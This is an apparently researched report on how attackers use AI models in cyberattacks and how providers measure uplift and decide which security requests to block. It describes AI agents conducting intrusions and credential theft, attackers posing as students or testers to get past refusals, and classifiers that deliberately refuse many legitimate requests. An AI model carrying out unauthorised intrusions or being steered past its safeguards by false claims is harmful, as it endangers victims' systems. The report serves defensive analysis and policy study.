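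In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, analysed conversation logs that AI tools had left on users' machines. These logs let Talos read people's work at length even though it did not provide the tools. One user had written down which machines a private bounty programme allowed researchers to test, which it excluded and what it paid for each grade of flaw. The user had also catalogued more than 40 findings and drafted a submission for each. Talos judged that this was a legitimate researcher whose work AI had made much faster.

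The intent of a Brazilian Portuguese speaker was harder to judge. Over 64 sessions, the user described the work as a penetration test, kept test spreadsheets, worked in a test environment and supplied a report with a security company's name on it. The user also had the model try around 1.9 million passwords against a login, all without success, and tested passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that its address did not belong to the target. The user could have been a careless consultant who exceeded their permission or a criminal who invented a client. Talos presents evidence for both explanations without choosing between them, although it had far more to go on than a provider has when it must answer a single request.

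In a third set of logs, a Chinese speaker repeatedly described the work as a hacking competition, where players attack systems built for the purpose. But the targets were live services, including platforms that stream surveillance camera footage, and a provider could have discovered this by checking them. The model carried out more than 4,200 actions over two very long sessions and found recordings that anyone could open without an account, some almost a day long.

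However, checking the target can come too late. Another user told the model they wanted software to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic, and the model wrote it. The model objected, repeatedly, only after the user began asking about nearly 2,000 Android televisions that were connecting to the software. By then the basic program existed, though Talos found no proof that the user had attacked anyone. Logs from a user's machine show when a model refused, but not whether the provider had flagged the account.

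### From questions to agents

In the 2024 cases, people used a model much as they would a search engine or a helpful colleague. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that over the previous year attackers had moved from using AI to be more productive to deploying malicious software with AI inside it. In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were increasingly interested in agents, but that it had not yet seen evidence of such capabilities in real attacks. Three months later, the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese group using agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. In most of the security cases that Anthropic published that September, AI carried out or coordinated the attack.

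Attackers in Anthropic's report vary widely in how much they delegate to Claude. At one end of the range, they talk to it as they would to an engineering assistant. Further along, they have it run commands in a victim's network while a person makes each decision about targets. At the far end, groups of agents attack several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision, though people generally still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Several of the most serious break-ins in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

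The change also affects what a provider can see. An agent working on a real system has to name the system, connect to it and read its responses, and all of that can pass through the model. Someone who only asks questions can leave out the target and do the rest elsewhere. Attackers who delegate the most may therefore be easier to identify than those who want a little advice, at least once someone reviews the whole record.

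Attackers still ask models for advice. In the same May edition, Google writes that they most often use language models as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. Some asked who works in the finance or security departments of large companies, and one tried to identify the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer. Anthropic selected notable operations while Google described common behaviour, so the two accounts don't conflict. Google gives no figures, though, and "research and troubleshooting" may include help with a fault in the middle of an attack as well as preparation by questions alone. The boundary between advice and other uses has also blurred, as when a North Korean group sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse vulnerabilities and check exploits.

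Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) also lists research into publicly reported vulnerabilities among attackers' current uses of AI. Its example is Emerald Sleet's interest in a particular flaw, but Microsoft had already reported that interest in February 2024, so the example is not new evidence that the practice continues.

None of these cases shows someone asking only harmless-looking questions and then using the answers to break into a system. The case of the group that phished the accounts it had looked up comes closest, but a search for credentials is suspicious from the start, and Google reports an attempt but no intrusion. The lack of a complete example is only weak evidence that such intrusions are rare. Providers usually cannot learn where someone used an answer, and a victim investigating a break-in has no reason to look for the questions that came before it.

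### What the case reports leave out

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so the share of them that involve agents is not a reliable guide to the share among all attackers. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks from February 2024 to October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), but that total includes scams and covert propaganda as well as hacking. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has case studies on scams, influence operations and one instance of "virtual targeting". Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two propaganda campaigns. Because OpenAI selects the cases, these two reports are not good evidence that intruders had stopped using ChatGPT.

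The companies also have an interest in how their reports are received. A report of a disrupted attack advertises the safeguards that caught it, and Anthropic uses its account of the 2025 campaign to argue that the abilities used in the attack also make Claude crucial for defence. This interest is no reason to doubt the basic facts, particularly where victims and authorities have received the evidence. But companies have less reason to publicise attacks they noticed only after the damage was done, and they cannot report attacks they never noticed.

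Each provider sees mainly its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude in the 2025 campaign, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If an attacker asks one company's model about a flaw and another's about a network, neither company sees all the questions. Stolen access makes the attacker even harder to identify, because the requests appear under an honest customer's name.

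In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability in a popular administration program. From the style and structure of the code, Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, and they did not believe the model was Gemini. Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan, possibly before anyone used the exploit. Google had the finished exploit but none of the requests that led to it, and if the criminals used a provider's model, that provider may have seen only the requests.

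Talos' logs avoid some of these problems because no provider selected them and they come from several companies' tools. But they are also biased, because they come from people who left their records where a security company could find them. Attackers who delete their records are missing from the logs, much as attackers who hide their infrastructure are missing from the providers' reports.

A complete list of attackers would still leave out the honest users whose requests looked the same, and without them a provider cannot tell how much suspicion a pattern deserves. GTG-10007's laboratory work is an example. The report shows that one group of students skilled at finding flaws was also breaking into companies, but not how many other students were doing only the same research.

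## How much do AI models help attackers?

The documented cases show that attackers use AI models, but they seldom show what the attackers would have managed without one. Uplift, the difference between the two, is in its simplest form a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Researchers can make the same comparison in hours, dollars or numbers of victims. The chance of success without the model is usually harder to establish, because nobody can rerun a real attack without it.

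### What attackers already have

In its post on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Part of the rating is "capability gain", meaning how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. If someone had gotten a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would count it as a serious capability gain. The same discovery with a present-day model would count as no gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain ranks at the bottom of the severity scale, however easy it is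 to use.

Any measurement of uplift can therefore go out of date. It also depends on whether the alternatives include other AI models. Anthropic includes them, and treats finding a vulnerability as high-uplift only if other widely available models could not easily find it. This rule makes sense for deciding whether to restrict one model, since an attacker who is refused can use another, but it can hide the total effect. If five companies released equally capable models on the same day, none would provide uplift over the other four, even if all of them made attackers far more dangerous than they had been the day before. The alternatives also improve quickly. The Decoder reports a British government estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks.

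Uplift can also be negative. For example, a novice can waste an afternoon on a model's confident wrong answer. Anthropic's scale partly accounts for this with a lower score when only some of a model's outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

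How much a model helps an attacker also depends on whether it answers questions, finds vulnerabilities, or carries out an operation by running the tools itself. A model that does well in one of these roles may not do well in another. For example, it might discover a flaw that no human had noticed and still be a poor guide for a beginner. The harmless-looking questions that providers find so difficult to judge belong to the first role, for which there is the least evidence.

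### A trial with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, withhold it from others, and set both groups the same tasks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, describe a randomised trial of this kind that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, because the trial focused on non-expert attackers.

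The challenges included three complete attack chains, in which participants had to complete a series of steps to reach a goal. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates for whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

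This result does not rule out an effect. If 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half of each group finished, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 22 percentage points. A trial of that size would therefore fail to detect a real gain of 18 points more often than not. The failures on the harder chains are more informative, because they show that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn novices into capable intruders, at least within the eight hours participants had.

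Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant. They also exclude everyone who failed, and because AI may have changed who succeeded, the groups being compared were no longer randomly chosen.

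The models' safeguards were active during the trial. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The models would presumably have helped more without refusals, so the trial is better evidence of the help attackers get from a provider's service than of the models' knowledge.

This study comes closest to measuring how much harmless-looking questions help attackers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of those questions. Although the opening steps of an attack chain may well involve reconnaissance, RAND's summary of the results gives no separate figure for it, and participants could use AI throughout the challenge. No published trial seems to have isolated reconnaissance-style questions. To do so, researchers would have to limit one group to asking such questions, give another group only a search engine, and compare how far each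 got against the same target.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared 41 participants who worked with AI at a live university-level hacking contest with autonomous agents attempting the same challenges. It can't show how much AI improved people's performance, because it had no group of people without AI.

The evidence is clearer for defensive work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested administrators on the rules that decide who may sign in to an organisation's systems. Those with a purpose-built AI agent were 48% more accurate on average than those without it and, at the same level of accuracy, 43% faster. These percentages can't be assumed to apply to attackers with a general chatbot, since the job was narrow and the agent was made for it. But they show that AI can help defenders too, which a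 trial that pits attackers against a fixed target doesn't measure.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND's result was out of date within a month. RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), on 25 June. The researchers gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, using two of Anthropic's newer models and prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

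This measures help with carrying out an operation rather than with answering questions. If a novice could get the same result, AI would raise their chance of success on the harder challenges from almost zero to near certainty. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do it. They may be right, but no novices took part in the retest. The researchers ran the agent themselves and stepped in when a process got stuck, which a complete beginner might not know how to do. One model also built on progress another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

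A larger reservation is that the targets were vulnerable systems with nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need defenders who can notice an attack and respond, although such tests are much more expensive and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

Tests by the British institute, AISI, also show rapid improvement. AISI measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own by how long those tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier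 rate.

AISI also builds simulated networks for models to attack, including one that requires a 32-step intrusion into a company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed this intrusion in two of ten attempts, and that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it before. GPT-5.5 also passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test narrower skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Two successes in ten would be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but each failed attempt on a defended network risks detection.

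### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Providers have to choose safeguards before they release a model, and usually before anyone has run a trial with people. OpenAI rates its models by what they can do in tests. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, meaning systems set up to resist attack, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

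Critical is more demanding, and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and develop working exploits for them. It must manage this at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

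The definition of High depends partly on what attackers can already do, since a bottleneck is something that currently holds them back. The definition of Critical describes only the model's capabilities, so a model could in principle reach Critical and give attackers little uplift if they already had an equally capable one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there, but applied the rating as a precaution because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of the company's own security tests and OpenAI could no longer rule the rating out. In one test, the model had to carry out complete operations in simulated networks. Given 16 attempts at each of 15 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 12 of them, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. The simulated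 networks were easier than real ones because they had less clutter and no defenders to interrupt the model.

Irregular, an outside AI security company, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The model did not solve any of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a multi-stage test in which a model has to plan, choose between branches and recover when something goes wrong. Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Irregular's results for Astra were very different, and Astra became the first OpenAI model with a Critical rating.

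| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating | High, as a precaution | Critical |
| Multi-stage scenarios solved at least once | None | 9 of 10 |
| Short challenges: simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evading detection | 53% | 52% |

Astra's average success rate on the multi-stage scenarios was 59%, so it often failed at tasks it could sometimes do. Progress was also more gradual than it appears in the table, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an intermediate model, had already solved six of the ten scenarios.

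The short challenges are a rougher guide because Irregular may not have used the same set for both models, and the software around a model affects its score. GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, but Irregular ran it in different software. The score for evading detection still stands out because it stayed at about half while the others reached 100%. Evasion matters much more to an intruder who needs to stay in a network for months than to one who can copy the data and leave within a few hours.

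OpenAI based the Critical rating largely on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. Its experts gave the model a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without contributing ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working series of exploits against a browser. The experts later found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, but Astra adapted the exploits to that release in another 12 hours. In less than 12 hours, it also developed an exploit that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine running a hardened operating system.

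Irregular's results were more mixed. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

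It is unclear how this fits with OpenAI's success against hardened targets. The targets were different, "hardened" covers a wide range of protection, and OpenAI is withholding the product names and configurations because some systems may still be unpatched. The definition of Critical also requires success in "many" systems, which leaves room for judgement. Still, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, a firmer conclusion than in February, when it said only that it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex.

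These tests measure what a model can do, but how much it helps attackers also depends on their access to it. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or more time might improve them. For a criminal with an ordinary account, they could be closer to an upper bound. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced security work, with more defenders to follow. At least some of the published scores come from a version that allows this work.

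### Speed, scale and depth

The strongest argument from real attacks that uplift is already large comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Anthropic measures uplift by the extra harm attackers caused, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of their operations. Most of the report's evidence concerns agents that carried out operations.

Anthropic argues that AI is more dangerous for helping attackers move faster through every stage of an intrusion, against more victims and with fewer people, than for its ability to develop exploits. It thinks commentators concentrate too much on exploits. It reports that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over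 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

Anthropic uses "depth" to mean roughly how far attackers can get into systems they don't already know. An unusual or badly documented network used to give an organisation some protection, because an intruder had to spend time working it out. Anthropic says that AI makes such systems easy to understand. It also describes a Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products began to detect it, so new detections no longer delayed the group for long.

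Benchmarks can't supply this kind of evidence, but Anthropic could only see what these people did with Claude and had to estimate what they would have done without it. A skilled group might have bought tools or hired help instead. The cases were also chosen because they were notable, so they can't show how much a typical attacker gains.

The methods were mostly familiar as well. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were scanning the internet for unpatched systems, stealing data for extortion and reselling access before they had AI. The uplift can still be large if AI lets them use the same methods on many more targets. But because the methods are familiar, the usual precautions still help. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to patch known vulnerabilities and to prepare for attackers who persist for longer because they have AI.

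### The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit

If AI were helping attackers a lot with vulnerabilities, more vulnerabilities should be turning up in attacks. The company VulnCheck tracks exploitation, and its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in that period. The figure was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7% at its peak in late 2023. By mid-November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published in 2026, and *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the exploited share was still about 1.4%.

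Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. He concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest" and that the warnings have been stronger than the evidence supports.

The figures are a useful check on the more alarming predictions, but the share of published vulnerabilities that are exploited is a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers. The share fell because publications rose by 45% from the previous six months while exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10%. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers, quoted by Cornelißen, attributes most of the growth in publications to AI-assisted searching. Researchers and companies who report what they find do much of that searching, and their reports can lower the share even when attackers are exploiting more flaws than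 before.

Even if attackers exploit a steady share of vulnerabilities, the number they exploit grows as the total grows. If 1.4% is right for the 100,222 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck had counted by 13 November, attackers had begun exploiting about 1,400 in 2026. In all of 2025, 48,150 vulnerabilities were published, and at that year's first-half rate of 1.9%, attackers would have begun exploiting about 900. The percentages are rounded, so this is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the number in under eleven months of 2026 was about half again as large as in all of 2025.

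The comparison with flaws found by AI has a different weakness. Researchers who find a flaw with AI usually get credit when it is published, while criminals who find one keep quiet. The 1,061 vulnerabilities are therefore mainly ones that defenders found first, and their low rate of exploitation may partly show that reporting works.

The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities faster is mixed. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, almost the same as in the two previous years. Garrity cautions that the numbers for 2026 will rise, because evidence of exploitation often appears long afterwards.

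Google's figures show faster growth. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, an increase of 71%. Exploited zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. VulnCheck's total works out at more than 80 a month, so the two organisations must be counting different things, and their growth rates aren't directly comparable.

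Both counts also miss most of what Anthropic describes. Neither count rises when an attacker uses one old flaw against a hundred more victims or gets in with a stolen password. The counts don't show which attackers used an AI model, or whether they asked it to write an exploit or only to explain a flaw.

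## Where do providers draw the line between allowed and blocked requests?

Providers have to decide which security requests their models will answer, even though they don't know exactly how much each answer would help an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the categories they use, which are based mainly on the technique or task involved. Both companies restrict some work that honest professionals do every day.

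### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains the classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5 to tell four kinds of security request apart, and intends a different response to each.

| Category | Broad examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, taking stolen data out of a network | Block all |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block for now |
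| Low-risk dual-use | Gathering public information about systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow |

The prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Anthropic blocks even those that defenders use, such as evading detection, because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. The category covers only computer attacks, including deceptive emails that deliver malicious software. Scams that don't involve a computer attack fall outside these classifiers, though Anthropic uses separate ones for some of that misuse.

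Anthropic's high-risk category includes most of a penetration tester's job, bug bounties, and security assessments of financial infrastructure, industrial control systems and the core of telephone networks. Anthropic expects to block all this work until it can better limit access to "known good actors", so the rule reflects how little it can find out about the person asking.

Uses in the low-risk category tend to be defensive. They include identifying systems, networks or people from public sources and scanning machines that anyone can reach from the internet. These are typical reconnaissance activities, but Anthropic says it does not find the category highly concerning. It still blocks a large fraction of these requests, though it does not say how large. An administrator who asks which of her company's machines are visible from outside may therefore get no answer, even though Anthropic would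 rather let the model give one.

The benign category includes courses, questions about historical vulnerabilities, and even reverse engineering of malware, which means taking malicious software apart to see how it works. Anthropic considers anything the classifiers block in this category a probable false positive.

### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks low-risk requests because classifiers make mistakes. A classifier typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the provider blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Some harmful requests score lower than some harmless ones, so no threshold separates them completely. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block many requests it would prefer to allow, and calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

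As a provider makes its classifier stricter, it usually blocks more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops, because the harmful requests still getting through are the ones that look most innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them harmful. At first its classifier blocks 80 harmful requests and 50 legitimate ones. The provider then makes the classifier stricter, and it blocks 95 harmful requests and 500 legitimate ones, which is 30 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one. If the provider tightens it again and it blocks 99 harmful requests and 1,500 legitimate ones, that ratio rises to 250 to one.

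Whether the last step is worth taking depends on what a missed request could lead to. A provider might reasonably refuse 250 administrators to keep one attacker from finding a flaw that no other tool can find. Refusing that many would be hard to justify if the attacker could get the same information from a search engine.

### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI published its scheme for classifying security requests in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The scheme has three categories. Low-risk dual-use requests have legitimate or educational uses but could plausibly support an unauthorised operation. High-risk dual-use requests involve complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems. Harmful actions, which OpenAI considers a step beyond dual-use, are unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems,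 such as stealing credentials or data. The scheme doesn't cover requests with no plausible use in an attack.

GPT-5.3-Codex is supposed to comply fully with low-risk requests and to withhold operational guidance for harmful actions. OpenAI is less consistent about high-risk requests. It says in one place that it trained the model to complete dual-use requests, and in another that the model leaves out high-risk information. It also says logged-in users could use the high-risk capabilities by default. However, it says frequent users had to verify their identity and some high-risk traffic went to a less capable model. An ordinary user could apparently get some high-risk help, but it isn't clear how much.

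Both companies want their models to help people write secure software, and both refuse to help with theft or destruction. They differ more in how they treat requests between these extremes.

| Activity | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering malware | Benign | Listed among the uses for verified users |
| Scanning publicly reachable systems | Low-risk | High-risk if on a large scale |
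| Developing complex exploits | High-risk, blocked | High-risk, available to verified users |
| Testing ways past detection | Prohibited | Listed among the uses for verified users |
| Taking stolen data | Prohibited | Harmful action |

Anthropic defines its strictest category by technique, so its classifiers should block a request to write malware even if the user plans to run it only on a test machine. OpenAI's definition of a harmful action depends on whose system is affected and whether the owner agreed, which is closer to the approach of criminal law. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply, however, because a request usually shows which technique is involved but seldom proves who owns the machine. The two policies differ less in practice than on paper, since OpenAI also trained its model to withhold operational guidance on creating malware, regardless of who asks.

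Anthropic and OpenAI also draw the line differently for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rule depends on what other widely available models can find, so the same request could move from high-risk to low-risk as those models improve. OpenAI's category depends on how the work is done, and research by agents counts as high-risk.

Anthropic is stricter, probably in part because Fable 5 is a later model. OpenAI also became stricter when its models improved. For example, it initially limited access to GPT-6 Astra.

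OpenAI has published figures on how accurately an automated monitor detects content in its high-risk and harmful categories, in both users' prompts and the model's answers. On a set of difficult examples, the monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in those categories. For prompts, it caught 77.8%, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI says it chose to catch as much as possible even though this would sometimes block low-risk use, which is the same choice Anthropic made with its safety margin.

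These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the examples included borderline cases and some that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor would do better on easier examples, but misuse is rarer in ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of its flags would be correct. In a separate exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the monitor should have blocked but hadn't, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI acknowledges that even experts who share its definitions may disagree about which category a borderline request belongs in.

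### Google's rules

Google offers different versions of a model to different users. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Google gave the model first to trusted defenders, without its restrictions on security work, and that developers, companies and consumers would get it later. Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring rules list "Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive)" separately from Google's other models.

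Trusted users have limits too. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to organisations such as governments and healthcare providers. Its partners may carry out dual-use tasks, including authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defensive and academic research purposes.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* restricts what the public may do with its models, and the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations. One example it gives is attempting to generate content for dangerous or illegal activities. This describes a purpose, so it does not specify which questions about a vulnerability Gemini should answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes much the same kinds of safeguards as Anthropic's and OpenAI's: safety training, checks while the model is in use, monitoring after launch,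 and special access for trusted users.

### Safe completion

A model can also give part of an answer instead of refusing. In what OpenAI calls safe completion, the model gives the most helpful answer it can without information it considers high-risk. For example, it might explain what kind of mistake causes a flaw in a web server, how to tell whether a server is affected and how to fix the flaw, but not how to exploit it.

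Safe completion also makes the model's decision easier. Deciding whether to refuse often requires guessing what the user intends, whereas the model can decide what to leave out by examining its own answer for parts that would be dangerous if misused.

A general answer is enough for many administrators and students. It helps penetration testers less, because they often need the operational detail that the model withholds. Safe completion also does little to stop intruders from combining allowed answers to prepare an attack. They may need only general explanations because they already know how to use them, or they may get the missing detail from another model.

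How much the model withholds also matters. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex followed the company's policy slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking but was more helpful with legitimate security work. OpenAI doesn't say by how much, so it is hard to tell whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

Partial help is easiest to define when the model is giving advice. An agent that carries out only the harmless steps of a task may already have changed a live system by the time it stops. Linder and colleagues suggest that a provider could let a model explain a task or write code for it, but not carry it out. This would leave more of the work to the user, who would still need the skill to do it.

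### Rating a request by its content

Linder and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, propose drawing the line without guessing at intent. They wrote two requests to collect files in a company's cloud storage that appeared to contain passwords and then delete the activity logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but all three leading models they tested refused one and complied with the other.

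Linder and colleagues would rate such a request on five parameters, ignoring the user's stated purpose. Their experts rated this one as follows.

| Parameter | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Meaningful, because it would perform core steps of the theft |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user were an attacker | Moderate, because the stolen passwords could open other systems |
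| Technical complexity | The security expertise the response would demonstrate | Low to moderate, because the steps are standard cloud operations |
| Defensive benefit | How much complying could improve security | Limited without more context |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would make such a request | Low, because defenders rarely need to do this |

Contribution, complexity and risk together estimate how much an attacker would gain. The gain is large if the model does much of the work, the attacker lacks the skill to do it alone, and the finished attack would cause serious harm. Benefit and frequency indicate what defenders would lose if the model refused. A small benefit can add up across thousands of honest users, while harm is more concentrated, since Linder and colleagues argue that a small fraction of attacks causes most of it. Technical complexity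 also matters for defenders, because a difficult answer can help an inexperienced defender do work that once required a specialist.

One answer could help with several attacks, and a provider can average the possible harm across them or assume the worst case. The choice matters a lot for common questions, because almost any knowledge of networks could contribute to some disaster if the attacker did enough of the remaining work. Raters following the paper use the highest contribution across all reasonable attacks, so the result depends on what they consider reasonable.

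Each provider has to set its own policy for which ratings lead to a refusal, and the paper offers three examples. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under that policy, the model would refuse the cloud-storage request. It would also refuse a request to improve the settings that protect a company's domain name and email from forgery. The experts thought that request contributed almost nothing to an attack and had significant defensive benefit, but they rated its risk as medium. The other two policies would allow this request, and the paper calls the strictest policy overly restrictive.

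The framework can distinguish between requests that fall under the same attack technique. Intruders often make a program start automatically so that they keep their access after a machine restarts. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts this in the same class whether the target is a Windows computer or a specialised network device. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky, less technically demanding and more common among honest users. They rated the defensive benefit of both requests as "negligible", although the Windows request has "meaningful defensive relevance" according to the paper's discussion. This disagreement could change whether the Windows request is allowed under a policy that requires some defensive benefit.

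The paper offers little evidence that the framework would work in practice. Security experts wrote requests ranging from benign to clearly malicious and rated them. Whenever two requests with identical ratings seemed to deserve different treatment, they revised the parameters, stopping when they found no obvious counterexample. This shows that the framework can express the distinctions those experts cared about. But the people who built it also judged when it was good enough, and they did not measure how many attackers a policy based on it would stop or how many defenders it would obstruct. Linder and colleagues call the result a synthesis of expert judgement and don't present it as objective measurement.

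*Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's summary of the paper, acknowledges that a provider would also need software to assign the ratings. Experts could supply examples to train it, but they may disagree, as the raters did about how much experience one task required. The paper also calls the raters' estimates of frequency "highly subjective", because people tend to judge by the organisations where they have worked. It recommends using data on real requests instead.

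### Stated intent and its limits

The best reason to ignore stated intent is that attackers will lie about it if a good explanation gets them more help from a model. Google found attackers posing as students in hacking competitions and as security researchers to get information that Gemini would otherwise have withheld. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that their work was defensive testing.

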